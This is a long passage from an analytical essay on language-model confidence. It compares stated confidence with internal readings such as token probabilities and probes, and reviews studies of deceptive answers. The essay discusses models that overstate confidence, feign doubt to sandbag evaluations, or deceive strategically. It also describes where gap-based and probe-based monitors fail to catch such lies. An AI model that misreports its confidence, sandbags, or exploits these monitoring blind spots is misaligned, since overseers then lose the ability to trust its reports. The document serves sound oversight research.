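Next, Kumaran and colleagues looked in Gemma for a common source of the two signals. They took the hidden state at the last token before the model chose an option, and fitted regressions to both kinds of confidence:

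| Confidence the regression predicts | $R^2$ from the hidden state alone | Added by the hidden state beyond the other confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.58 | +0.45 |
| Stated confidence | 0.39 | +0.27 |

Adding the other kind of confidence to a regression that already included the hidden state improved it by less than 0.003. The researchers conclude that stated and internal confidence are both partial readouts of a richer internal state.

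The 0.45 is less surprising than the 0.27. The model computes the option probabilities from this token's hidden state, so the state was bound to predict them. The rating comes from a later prompt, so the 0.27 shows that information present before the choice carries over to the rating.

This result seems to conflict with the trivia experiment, where the hidden state before the answer predicted stated confidence only weakly and steering it had no effect. The question format probably explains the difference. In a multiple-choice question, the model reads every option before it picks one, so it can evaluate them in advance, whereas the answer to an open question doesn't exist until the model writes it. As a check, the researchers tested the hidden state at the end of the question, before the options appeared, and found that it predicted neither stated nor internal confidence.

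The experiment also tested whether Gemma's hidden states held more information about its errors than its stated confidence conveyed. A probe trained to predict correctness from the same hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.59, slightly worse than token probability. With both kinds of confidence controlled for, the probe's remaining signal predicted abstention no better than chance, at 0.51. If Gemma had a more accurate internal estimate of its errors, the experiment found no sign that it affected abstention, where it would have been most useful.

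The hidden states still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77 after the researchers controlled for both kinds of confidence, and 0.75 after all the other controls. Nobody yet knows what this extra signal is, but it means that the stated number and the token probability together miss a good deal of what decides whether the model answers.

The word "causal" in the title refers partly to a steering experiment. Pushing Gemma's hidden states in one direction cut abstention to 7%, and pushing them in the opposite direction raised it to 66.5%. But the researchers built the steering vector from the difference between the model's confidence in its best option and its confidence in abstaining. Gemma always chose the most likely option and so abstained whenever that option was abstaining, which made steering along this vector almost certain to change how often it abstained. The experiment shows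 that a direction in the hidden states controls whether the model answers, but it is weak evidence that the direction represents how likely the model is to be right.

### Tuning and prompting

Instruction tuning can't be the whole cause of the gap, because Miao and Ungar found nearly unrelated probes and poorly calibrated stated confidence in base models too. Tuning could still make the gap worse. Miao and Ungar also applied steering vectors from base models to the instruct versions. In Llama-3.1-8B's instruct version, this moved stated confidence from 88% to as low as 11% and as high as 96%, so the direction was still there after tuning.

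Miao and Ungar suggest that instruct models are overconfident because they fail to read out a signal they still contain. The result shows only that the models still have a direction for raising and lowering the stated number, not whether they still have an accurate estimate. Distortion explains the result at least as well, since tuning may have moved the model's usual position along that direction.

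It is hard to tell how far tuning moved stated confidence. With no steering, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B had an average stated confidence on MMLU of 48.5% in one set of results and 18.7% in another, for the same layer. Since these figures from one paper differ by about 30 points, the difference between a base and an instruct model could come partly from the setup. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues is no clearer, because whether tuning helped depended on the measure.

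The evidence that prompts distort stated confidence is stronger. In a third prompt, Miao and Ungar asked the model to rate its confidence and then solve the problem. They subtracted the average hidden state of low-confidence cases from that of high-confidence cases, did the same for incorrect and correct answers, and compared the two directions. When the prompt asked only for a rating, the directions were partly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to +0.26. With the third prompt, they opposed each other at every layer, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63, so hidden states associated with higher stated confidence looked more like those for questions the model got wrong.

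They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model mistakes the effort of solving a hard problem for engagement, which raises its confidence. But they report taking the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had solved anything, and the prompt asked for the rating first. Since the prompt was different, the simplest explanation is that asking for a solution changes how the model represents its confidence.

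The size of the reversal is also uncertain. The +0.26 comes from layer 21 and the −0.63 from layer 15. Hidden states also tend to vary mostly along a few directions, so large cosines can arise more easily between differences of averages than between random vectors. The +0.26 and the near-zero cosine between the probes both compare accuracy with rating-only confidence, so how related the two look depends on how one computes the directions.

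Prompts also change how a model acts on its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. With the wording used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Another model then wrote 20 paraphrases of that prompt, and 13 of them made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

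GPT-4o followed the instruction to abstain below a given confidence level, but cautiously. When told to abstain below 46%, it abstained half the time even when its rescaled token probability was 80%. In the audit by Ghosh and colleagues, small models claimed at least 90% confidence and then often passed on the question. They may have passed because of a cautious policy rather than doubt, so passing alone doesn't show that their stated confidence was false.

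A prompt could lower a model's stated confidence by changing its evaluation of the answer, or by changing only how it reports that evaluation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* leaves this open, but its method could be used to tell the two apart. The model stores its evaluation at the line break after the answer, so an instruction to "be cautious" placed after the line break can't change that stored evaluation. If the rating falls anyway, the instruction acted between the stored evaluation and the stated number. If the instruction came before the question instead, a researcher could read the state at the line break to check whether the evaluation had changed too.

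## From a gap to a misreport, premise by premise

Suppose an overseer has measured a confidence gap on one answer and ruled out mistakes in the measurement. She still needs an argument to get from the gap to the conclusion that the model misreported its confidence. A careful version has four premises:

1. Some internal reading tracks how likely the model takes its answer to be right.
2. The stated confidence purports to report that likelihood.
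3. An honest report would match the internal reading, apart from harmless distortions of scale and format.
4. This gap is not a harmless distortion.

If all four hold, the stated confidence is a misreport.

In the invented example, the model states 95% confidence in Mercury and its sampling consistency is 70%. If the model takes Mercury to be 70% likely, and nothing about the scale explains the difference, it claimed 25 points more confidence than it has.

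A misreport here is any stated confidence that differs from the confidence the model has, regardless of intent. A person who says "I'm positive" about everything often misreports his confidence without meaning to deceive anyone.

### The case for the argument

Because Evans and colleagues define honesty by what a system believes and not by what is true, they suggest that developers might build a lie detector for some AI systems that looks for mismatches between statements and beliefs. They say it could catch overconfident claims as well as lies. Such a detector would be most useful for claims too advanced for people to check directly.

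They also give reasons not to rely on it. A developer who wanted a system that could lie undetected could build one that is very hard to interpret. And a large system may have no single part that says something it doesn't believe. They compare this to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats a claim that other staff know is false. We might say the company lied, although the spokesperson didn't. A language model with a readout failure would be in a similar position. Whether the 95% is then a misreport depends on whether "the confidence the model has" means the confidence of the whole network or of the part that answers.

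### Does the model have a confidence to report?

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who write about a model's confidence usually mean literally that the model has credences, as people do. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive.

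A model's own reports don't establish that it has credences, or degrees of belief, because training on human text would teach it to talk about confidence whether or not it had any. Its abilities don't establish this either. A model that can navigate an environment described in text might have credences about where things are, or it might only have learned statistical patterns in language that produce the same answers. Probes can predict from hidden states whether a statement is true, so the hidden states contain that information, but it needn't take the form of a belief. Keeling and Street point out that a probe would also succeed if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth. Even if the model does have beliefs, they might be all-or-nothing.

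If models have no credences, no stated number can misreport one, and a confidence gap is only a difference between two measurements.

One reply draws on the behaviourist view, common in economics, that an agent's credences are whatever numbers best explain its choices. On this view, a credence doesn't have to be a particular object inside the model. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether such numbers exist for language models. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average. For each case they asked 16 questions in separate prompts. One asked for a probability, two for a rating on a five-step scale, and thirteen for a decision, such as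 whether to test the patient.

They then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1 explains all 16 responses to a case. The probability of a yes decision rises with $z$:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

Here $a_j$ is the response to question $j$, and $\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. If a language model's responses to the same case were barely related, no value of $z$ would predict them. For the most capable models, $z$ inferred from some of the responses ranked the others correctly in 80% to 95% of comparisons. The rankings were much less accurate for less capable models. Letting $z$ be two numbers instead of one made no detectable difference.

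There is other evidence that models are becoming more coherent. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) found that larger and more capable base models updated their credences more nearly as Bayes' theorem requires. But *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work showing that models can't report credences that obey the basic axioms of probability. People don't obey them perfectly either, so this isn't a decisive objection.

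The behaviourist reply seems strong enough for capable models making simple decisions. A single number, $z$, predicts what they do, and it is reasonable to call it their confidence. This doesn't show that any internal reading measures $z$, because Smolin and Wilder inferred it entirely from responses and never looked at token probabilities or hidden states.

### Which internal reading would measure it?

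Token probabilities are probabilities of words, while a credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition. Keeling and Street reject every rule they consider for converting token probabilities into credences. Suppose a prompt asks "Does Mercury have the hottest surface in the Solar System?" and the next token is "Yes" with probability 0.42, "yes" with 0.08, "No" with 0.20, "Probably" with 0.15, and a token that doesn't answer the question with the remaining 0.15.

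| Rule | Credence in "Mercury" | Keeling and Street's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Take the probability of "Yes" | 0.42 | Other tokens mean the same thing |
| Add up all the tokens that mean yes | 0.50 | Some of the probability goes to irrelevant tokens, so yes and no don't add up to 1 |
| Divide that sum by the total for yes and no | 0.71 | It ignores "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim |

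Counting "Probably" as a yes would give 0.76, but that treats a hedge as full agreement. There is no obvious way to combine a 15% chance of saying "Probably" with a 42% chance of saying "Yes". Rewording the question can also change all the numbers without changing its meaning.

Comparing the stated confidence with the results of every defensible rule partly answers this objection. The rules above give 0.42 to 0.76, and a stated 95% is higher than all of them. A stated 75% would fall within that range, so the comparison would be inconclusive.

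Another problem with sampling consistency is that the person running the model can change it by adjusting the temperature, $T$. The scores are divided by $T$ before softmax, so a low temperature makes the most likely token even more likely. With the scores of 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, the top token has a probability of 0.98 at $T = 0.5$, 0.84 at $T = 1$ and 0.63 at $T = 2$. The model's weights are the same in all three cases, so its credence should be too. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from the full set of tokens. That removes the arbitrariness, but they still see no established reason why the share of samples that give an answer should equal the model's credence in it.

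Hidden states may be the better place to look for a model's beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) argues that the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work on models. We can offer a person a dollar if she is right, but a model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money. We do, however, have complete access to a model's internal computations. The paper proposes four criteria for calling an internal representation a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

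| Criterion | What it requires | Where readings have fallen short |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right on settled questions that the model should be able to answer | One kind of probe was over 80% accurate on common facts, but only 40–60% once the researchers added negated sentences |
| Coherence | Rephrasing a claim doesn't change the reading, and a claim and its negation get opposite readings | Contrast-Consistent Search also broke down on negated sentences |
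| Uniformity | The same method of reading works across subjects | The probe that Cho and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA scored below chance on HaluEval |
| Use | The model relies on the representation when it decides what to write | In Gemma, what a correctness probe added to the two confidence readings didn't predict abstention |

None of the internal readings described so far clearly meets all four. Correctness probes come closest on accuracy, partly because people supplied the answers they were trained on. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that supervised probes are hard to interpret as the model's own beliefs because they bring in outside information. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats its own probes' calibrated probabilities as estimates of how well the model's representations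 support a claim, and doesn't assume that the model has one underlying credence.

The accuracy criterion also requires an answer key, though a more limited one, because Herrmann and Levinstein restrict it to settled questions. This excludes claims such as "string theory is the correct framework for understanding quantum gravity". An overseer could test a reading on settled physics but would then have to trust it on the unassessed theorem. The premise that some internal reading tracks the model's confidence is therefore the weakest part of the argument at present, though it is an empirical claim that better tests could support.

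### Is the stated number a report?

The argument also assumes that the stated number is meant to describe a confidence the model already has. If the model judges its finished answer separately, as the experiments on Gemma suggest, the 95% isn't a report of the token probability of "Mercury".

We could reply that people do the same thing. Someone who answers a quiz question quickly and is then asked "Are you sure?" may think again before giving a number, and we still treat the number as a report of how sure he is now. This reply saves the premise, but the overseer then needs an internal reading that measures the later judgement instead of token probabilities, which measure the earlier one.

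Timing matters even more for models that reason at length. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model might answer Mercury in seven fresh attempts out of ten but be 95% sure at the end of one attempt whose reasoning happened to favor Mercury. The 70% and the 95% would both be accurate measurements of different things. For a fair comparison, the overseer would have to take the internal reading at the end of the same piece of reasoning.

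The stated number might also be an imitation of how a person would answer. Keeling and Street quote earlier researchers who noted that a model could be well calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. On this view the number isn't a report of anything, so the word "misreport" doesn't apply.

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way around this by defining deception as output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs in the people who receive it, whether or not the model has beliefs of its own. An inflated confidence of 95% would count because it makes users trust the answer too much. But under this definition, an overseer can only tell that users trust an answer too much by knowing how often such answers are right, which requires the answer key that the argument was supposed to avoid.

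A model may also have a confidence without knowing what it is. "I am 95% sure" is a statement about the model, so it is honest, in Evans and colleagues' sense, if the model believes it is 95% sure. The model could believe this and be wrong, just as a person can sincerely but wrongly say he isn't nervous. The 95% would still be a misreport under the definition used here, but the cause would be poor self-knowledge.

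Finally, the stated number may be the better measure of what the model believes. Smolin and Wilder compared how well $z$ predicted a model's decisions when they inferred it from all the other responses and when they used only the stated probability. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance. If sampling gave 70% and such a model stated 95%, its decisions might well fit the 95%. But the questions were neutral and gave the model no evident reason to overstate its confidence, so the stated number might not be reliable when the model has something to gain from sounding sure.

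### Telling a harmless distortion from a misreport

Suppose that for one model, an internal reading of 0.40 always comes with a stated confidence of 80%, 0.70 with 95%, and 0.90 with 99%. The two numbers never match, but either can be worked out from the other. These numbers fit two explanations equally well. The model may inflate its stated confidence by a fixed rule, which would make the 95% a misreport. Or the internal reading may be on a different scale, where 0.70 corresponds to a credence of 95%, which would make the 95% honest.

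With an answer key, the overseer could check how often answers with a reading of 0.70 are right and rescale the reading to match. But the rescaled reading would show the credence the model ought to have, which differs from its actual credence if the model is overconfident.

Tests that compare statements with decisions have a similar blind spot. Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and then, in a separate conversation, what they would do. They reasoned that an honest probability should contain everything the model knows that bears on the decision:

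$$a \perp \theta \mid p$$

Here $a$ is the action, $\theta$ is whether the patient has the disease, and $p$ is the stated probability. The formula means that once we know $p$, knowing $a$ does not help predict $\theta$. Suppose a model states 30% for two groups of patients but orders tests for only one, and that group has the disease more often. The model then has information that its stated probability leaves out. Across four medical settings, models' actions did reveal such information, but only a small amount for the strongest models.

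A second test checks that the choices shift steadily as $p$ rises. A model that inflated every probability by the same increasing rule would pass both tests. If it always says 50% when its credence is 30%, and 80% when its credence is 60%, the stated number carries the same information as the credence, and its actions add no more. Yamin and colleagues allow the agent to have any preferences, so an agent that held the inflated beliefs but was more reluctant to act could make the same choices. The first test also requires knowing which patients had the disease.

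Smolin and Wilder's data suggest a better way to fix the scale without an answer key. They told models when to act. In one version the model should say yes if the probability exceeds a threshold $t$. In another it could take a bet that wins $r$ points if the event happens and loses 1 point if it doesn't, which is worth taking when

$$p > t = \frac{1}{r+1}$$

With $r = 2$, the model should bet whenever its credence is above 33%. Suppose it always states 50% when its credence is 33%. If it acts on its credence, it will bet only when it states more than 50%. We could tell from the gap between 50% and 33% that it overstates its confidence, without knowing how any case turned out.

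Of the three models whose betting thresholds were compared, GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, came closest to the instructed thresholds. Weaker models often required a higher stated probability before betting. Overstatement would produce this pattern, but so would risk aversion, and weak models may simply follow the rule badly. The thresholds ran from only 5% to 33%, so the result doesn't show whether a stated 95% is inflated. Repeating the experiment with thresholds from 60% to 99% would be more useful to an overseer.

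The premise that the gap isn't a harmless distortion is therefore easier to defend than it first looks, but only with measurements beyond a single gap.

### Hard cases

The cases below show what a gap would look like in different situations. All the numbers are invented, and the cases assume that the model has a credence.

| Case | Credence in "Mercury" | Internal reading | Stated confidence | Gap | Misreport? |
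|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | No |
| False belief installed by training | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | No |
| Habitual overclaiming from training | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 | +0.35 | Yes, but not deliberate |
| Deliberate overstatement | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 | +0.35 | Yes |
| Feigned doubt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.40 | −0.55 | Yes |
| Both readings wrong together | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | Yes |
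| Internal reading wrong alone | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 | +0.25 | No |

**Honest error and installed beliefs.** No gap appears when a model is honestly wrong, and the argument doesn't predict one. This is worrying when training installed the false belief, a risk Evans and colleagues warn about. They add that a developer could install such a belief on purpose, and even make it active only when the system needs to state it.

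The result for these two cases depends on which internal reading is used. A probe trained on correctness might put Mercury at 0.31, as in the earlier example, because it has learned to recognize popular misconceptions. The gap would then be 0.64 even though the model stated exactly what it believed. The better a probe is at predicting the truth, the more often it will flag honest errors, which helps an overseer find wrong answers but makes it harder to identify misreports.

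Habitual and deliberate overstatement produce identical confidence numbers. Shi and colleagues call the first behavioural deception and the second strategic deception, and they stress that the two can't be distinguished from the output alone. A model that says a food supplement has strong clinical evidence may lack the facts, may have learned in training that people reward agreement, or may be trying to keep the user engaged. To call the statement strategic, they require evidence that the system has an objective, represents misleading the user as a way to reach it, and chose the statement for that reason.

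A developer can correct a habit of misreporting by changing the training signal and improving calibration. According to Shi and colleagues, a strategic deceiver instead requires limits on its objectives and on its awareness of its own situation. A confidence gap does not show which remedy is needed.

**Feigned doubt.** The gap is negative when a model states less confidence than it has internally. A model might do this to hide an ability during an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. An overseer who looks only for overconfidence would miss it. Averaging signed gaps over many answers would also hide it, because negative gaps cancel positive ones.

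The worst case for the argument is that token probability and sampling consistency are wrong together, which could plausibly happen. Suppose a model thinks the answer is Venus but has some reason to say Mercury. Once it is set on saying Mercury, "Mercury" becomes the most likely next token, and the model will probably say it in nearly every sample. Both measures will then be high, so if the model also claims to be 95% sure, there is no gap. These measures are therefore least useful when the model lies about both its answer and its confidence. A probe might still pick up the model's opinion, provided that it measures belief and that the intention to say Mercury doesn't affect it too.

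### Why agreement doesn't prove honesty

Three of the seven cases show no gap, and one of the three is a misreport. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes a similar limit on a different kind of test. When nobody can check whether a model is right, researchers can still check whether its answers to related questions fit together. For example, if a forecasting model gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass and a 50% chance that it won't, at least one of the numbers is wrong. One such failure proves that the model is inconsistent, but it is hard to prove that a model is consistent because there are far too many combinations of inputs to check.

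Agreement between stated and internal confidence has the same weakness as a passed consistency test. Passing is weak evidence because, as Herrmann and Levinstein explain, many properties other than truth are coherent. The set of claims that most Westerners believe, for instance, could pass many coherence checks. Yamin and colleagues give an extreme example for their own test, an agent that acts at random and states random probabilities. Its actions add no information to its stated probabilities, so it passes even though those probabilities are meaningless.

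A gap is also weaker evidence than a failed consistency test. The two forecasts for the bill must add up to 100%, whatever happens to it, but no such rule requires the share of samples naming Mercury to match the stated confidence in Mercury.

Both results still count as evidence. Suppose that 20% of a model's statements are misreports, that half of the misreports produce a gap, and that 20% of the honest statements do too. Out of 100 statements, 10 misreports and 16 honest statements would then show a gap, and 10 misreports and 64 honest statements would not. Finding a gap raises the chance of a misreport from 20% to 38%, and finding none lowers it to 14%. With these invented rates, the overseer should look more closely at statements with a gap but shouldn't stop worrying about the rest. Measuring the real rates requires experiments in which researchers know when the model is misreporting.

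### Comparing the gap across incentives

The most promising repair is to compare two gaps instead of interpreting one. The overseer asks the same question in two situations that differ only in what the model stands to gain from sounding confident, and looks at how the gap changes. Shi and colleagues call this approach incentive-sensitive evaluation and list it among four ways to measure strategic deception.

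Suppose the first prompt just asks for an answer and a confidence. The second adds that if the confidence is below 90%, the user will send the question to a different model. The overseer gets these results:

| | Neutral prompt | Prompt with the incentive | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.85 | 0.95 | +0.10 |
| Internal reading | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Gap | 0.25 | 0.35 | +0.10 |

The quantity of interest is the change in the gap:

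$$\Delta = (s_1 - c_1) - (s_0 - c_0) = (0.95 - 0.60) - (0.85 - 0.60) = 0.10$$

Here $s_0$ and $c_0$ are the stated confidence and the internal reading under the neutral prompt, and $s_1$ and $c_1$ are the same two quantities with the incentive.

This comparison deals with the problem of scale. If the internal reading is always 20 points too low, the true gaps are 0.05 and 0.15, but the change is still 0.10. A fixed rule for turning credences into stated numbers can't explain the change either, because it would give the same number for the same credence. If the model's credence was the same both times, 0.85 and 0.95 can't both match it, so at least one is a misreport, as in a failed consistency test. The overseer can conclude this without knowing what the credence was, as long as she has good reason to think that it didn't change.

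That is a much weaker assumption than the original premise about internal readings, but it still needs support, and so do several others.

**The internal reading would have moved if the credence had.** A reading that stays the same whatever the credence does is no evidence that the credence stayed the same. If the overseer reads the hidden state at the end of the question and places the incentive after it, the reading will be 0.60 in both situations, because the model hasn't processed the incentive yet. She should put the incentive first and check that the reading responds when the model receives real evidence about the answer. If the reading moves a little, say from 0.60 to 0.68, the problem of scale arises again, because a compressed reading might show a real rise in credence from 85% to 95% as a rise of only 8 points.

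**The situations differ only in incentive.** Any added text can shift stated confidence. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, even irrelevant text before the question raised it. The overseer therefore needs a third prompt with a harmless sentence of similar length. If that prompt alone raises the stated confidence from 0.85 to 0.92, the incentive can account for only 3 of the 10 points. A fourth prompt that rewards low confidence would be a further check, since a model that responds to incentives should then state lower confidence.

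**The incentive isn't evidence.** Telling a model that the user will pass doubtful answers to another system may suggest that the question is hard or that the user has a good alternative, so the model could reasonably change its credence.

**The change is larger than the noise.** Stated confidence varies from one attempt to the next, partly because the reasoning varies too. If the standard deviation of stated confidence across attempts is 0.15, the difference between the averages of ten attempts in each situation has a standard error of about 0.07, so a change of 0.10 could easily be chance. With 100 attempts in each, the standard error falls to about 0.02.

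Even a clear result wouldn't show that the model overstated its confidence deliberately. Training often rewards agreement, so a model may have learned to sound surer whenever a prompt suggests the user wants certainty, without having any objective of its own. The result would be evidence that the incentive influences the model's stated confidence. Shi and colleagues would also want evidence that the model represents misleading the user as a means to an end.

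A change of zero is harder to interpret. The model may be honest, it may not have noticed the incentive, or it may not care which system answers the question, much as Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that a model would care about money. It may also overstate its confidence equally in both situations. A model with a credence of 0.60 that always states 0.95 has a gap of 0.35 each time, so the comparison would miss the habitual overclaiming of small instruct models, which give near-maximum confidence to almost every answer.

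## Whether confidence readings catch deceptive answers in experiments

The invented example of 100 statements assumed that half of a model's misreports produce a gap. To measure the actual share, researchers would need answers known to be misreports, which they can't identify without knowing how confident the model was. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) ran an easier test in *Confidently Deceptive*. They collected deceptive answers, in which a model tries to give somebody a false impression, and checked whether confidence readings identified them.

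### Belief and commitment

Asad and colleagues separately measure belief and commitment, which a single confidence number can mix. Belief is the model's stated probability that its answer is correct, like the 95% for Mercury. Commitment is how firmly the model says it could defend the answer if challenged. A barrister who suspects her client is guilty has little belief in his innocence but may be highly committed to defending it.

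After each answer, the model rated its belief and its commitment on ten-category scales. Belief ran from "almost certainly incorrect" to "almost certainly correct", and commitment from "barely defensible" to "fully committed defense". The researchers converted the categories to 0.05, 0.15, and so on up to 0.95, then subtracted belief from commitment. The model stated both numbers and neither is an internal reading, so the difference isn't a confidence gap.

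The main experiment used three open models: Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash. The questions came from three collections. ThoughtCrime supplied 100 ethical dilemmas with two options each, and DeceptionBench supplied 300 scenarios that give the model a motive to mislead, such as advertising counterfeit luxury goods. MASK supplied 334 items about known facts or disinformation. Each model answered under five instructions:

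| Prompt | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| Neutral | An answer, after step-by-step reasoning |
| Persuasive | The answer the model believes is correct, delivered as confidently and persuasively as possible |
| Plain Falsehood | An incorrect answer, stated plainly |
| Credible Falsehood | An incorrect answer that appears honest |
| Inflated Falsehood | The same, with maximum certainty and the highest confidence category the model can justify |

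Another model, GPT-5-Nano, labelled the answers. It received the question, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, but not the two ratings. It was told to flag an answer only if it found evidence of an attempt to mislead someone, and not to flag honest mistakes or openly harmful advice. The labels, unlike the ratings, therefore depend on an answer key.

Student volunteers judged the answers by majority vote. They agreed with 94% of the monitor's deception flags, and the monitor flagged 89% of the answers they judged deceptive. Three other AI models labelled 600 answers using the same instructions and agreed with the monitor on 70% to 82% of them, so a fair number of the labels are open to dispute.

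### Lower belief in deceptive answers

Under the Neutral prompt, which didn't ask for anything false, the monitor flagged 47% of Qwen's answers on DeceptionBench and 27% on MASK. For GLM, it flagged 57% and 22%. Without instructions to deceive, GPT-OSS gave too few deceptive answers for a reliable comparison, and hardly any model answered deceptively on ThoughtCrime. The table shows the average ratings for Qwen and GLM under the Neutral prompt.

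| | Answers | Commitment | Belief | Commitment minus belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | Deceptive | 0.559 | 0.348 | +0.21 |
| | Other | 0.736 | 0.808 | −0.07 |
| Qwen, MASK | Deceptive | 0.462 | 0.255 | +0.21 |
| | Other | 0.631 | 0.714 | −0.08 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | Deceptive | 0.610 | 0.582 | +0.03 |
| | Other | 0.633 | 0.803 | −0.17 |
| GLM, MASK | Deceptive | 0.568 | 0.260 | +0.31 |
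| | Other | 0.638 | 0.748 | −0.11 |

The difference was positive for deceptive answers and negative for the rest in all four comparisons, and the same was true under the Persuasive prompt. An additional model, DeepSeek-R1, showed the same pattern, clearly on MASK but only barely on DeceptionBench.

However, these models' commitment was 2 to 18 points lower for deceptive answers than for other answers. The difference turned positive because belief fell further, by 22 to 49 points. In effect, the models gave misleading answers and then rated them as probably wrong when asked.

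Models still rated their deceptive answers lower than their other answers when Asad and colleagues showed them the answers again in a fresh conversation, without the original instruction. The low ratings therefore weren't only a product of the original conversation. On MASK, Qwen gave its deceptive answers an average belief of 0.16 and its other answers 0.77. The difference was smallest for GLM on DeceptionBench, where the averages were 0.56 and 0.81.

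### What the ratings measure

It isn't always clear what a low belief rating refers to. In one DeceptionBench scenario, a salesperson has to make customers believe that a counterfeit item is authentic. Qwen recommended describing how the item looked without naming any brand, and rated this answer "almost certainly incorrect". A recommendation isn't true or false, so the rating may have meant that the customer would be misled, or that the advice was wrong to give. Either meaning would help an overseer, but the rating would not be a probability that a claim is true.

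When the prompt asked for a falsehood, the difference between commitment and belief seems to have depended more on that instruction than on whether the monitor saw deception. Under Inflated Falsehood on MASK, the difference was +0.64 for Qwen's deceptive answers and +0.69 for its unflagged ones. The unflagged answers aren't necessarily honest, since a model may openly present its answer as false.

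The paper's most striking result came from demanding maximum certainty. On ThoughtCrime, this raised Qwen's average commitment to its deceptive answers from 0.44 to 0.85, while belief stayed between 0.05 and 0.08. Asad and colleagues conclude that models can report more confidence in defending answers that they still rate as unlikely to be true. But the field names may also explain the result. The models had to write their commitment in a field called "Confidence" and their belief in one called "Truth Confidence", so a model told to report the highest confidence category may have raised the field with the matching name.

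Training can also change one rating without much changing the other. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen on about 22,600 dilemmas, each paired with the unethical choice and none containing a confidence rating. Under the Neutral prompt, this raised commitment by about 10 points on DeceptionBench and MASK and left average belief almost unchanged. Higher commitment also seems to make deceptive answers more influential. Volunteers compared two deceptive answers to the same question, and in 37 of the 47 comparisons where they had a preference, they were more likely to be influenced by the one with higher commitment. One answer in each pair came from the original Qwen and the other from the fine-tuned version, so the answers may have differed in other ways that readers noticed.

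### Which reading detects deception best

Asad and colleagues tested six scores as detectors. The table gives each score's AUROC for separating deceptive answers from the rest when the prompt didn't ask for a falsehood. According to the paper, these figures cover the Neutral and Persuasive prompts, but the answer counts match those for the Neutral prompt alone.

| Sign of deception | Qwen, DeceptionBench | Qwen, MASK | GLM, DeceptionBench | GLM, MASK |
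|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low belief | 0.884 | 0.864 | 0.716 | 0.825 |
| Low commitment | 0.732 | 0.723 | 0.558 | 0.649 |
| Commitment minus belief | 0.756 | 0.823 | 0.705 | 0.819 |
| Low P(True) | 0.710 | 0.856 | 0.643 | 0.642 |
| Commitment minus P(True) | 0.616 | 0.809 | 0.526 | 0.500 |
| Low average token probability | 0.603 | 0.608 | 0.522 | 0.737 |

Low belief detected deceptive answers best in every column. Subtracting it from commitment made detection worse, because commitment was also lower for deceptive answers, which cancelled part of the signal. The paper also reports an AUROC of up to 0.99 when it pools all five prompts, but that figure partly measures how well the score identifies which prompt the model received.

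The score most like a confidence gap is commitment minus P(True), because it subtracts an internal reading from a statement. It did worse than P(True) alone in all four columns, and for GLM it was close to chance. Commitment isn't a claim about correctness, though, so belief minus P(True) would be the proper comparison. The paper doesn't test that as a detector, but it reports both averages for answers under the Neutral prompt, which is enough to work out the average gap:

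| Belief minus P(True) | Qwen, DeceptionBench | Qwen, MASK | GLM, DeceptionBench | GLM, MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | −0.073 | +0.017 | −0.305 | −0.549 |
| Other answers | +0.063 | −0.116 | −0.139 | −0.144 |

Overstated confidence should appear as large positive gaps on the deceptive answers, but there are none. Qwen's gaps are small and don't point in a consistent direction. GLM's are large but negative, because GLM stated low confidence in its deceptive answers while P(True) was mostly high. The researchers consider P(True) unreliable for GLM. If they are right, GLM's large gaps come from a bad internal reading.

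Comparing commitment with token probabilities gave no more consistent results. The researchers put commitment and the average token probability on a common scale, with zero set at each model's non-deceptive answers under the Neutral prompt. Across models, the difference between the two for deceptive answers ranged from −0.54 to +0.80 standard deviations. The token average covers everything the model wrote, including its reasoning and the ratings, so it is a poor measure of confidence in the answer.

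They also looked for signs of deception in the hidden states. While Qwen was judging answers, a linear probe distinguished deceptive answers from ordinary ones with an AUROC of at least 0.90. Most similar probes on the hidden states from which Qwen had written the answers scored no more than 0.69, and many random directions scored just as high. So the experiment found no evidence that Qwen recognized the deception as it wrote.

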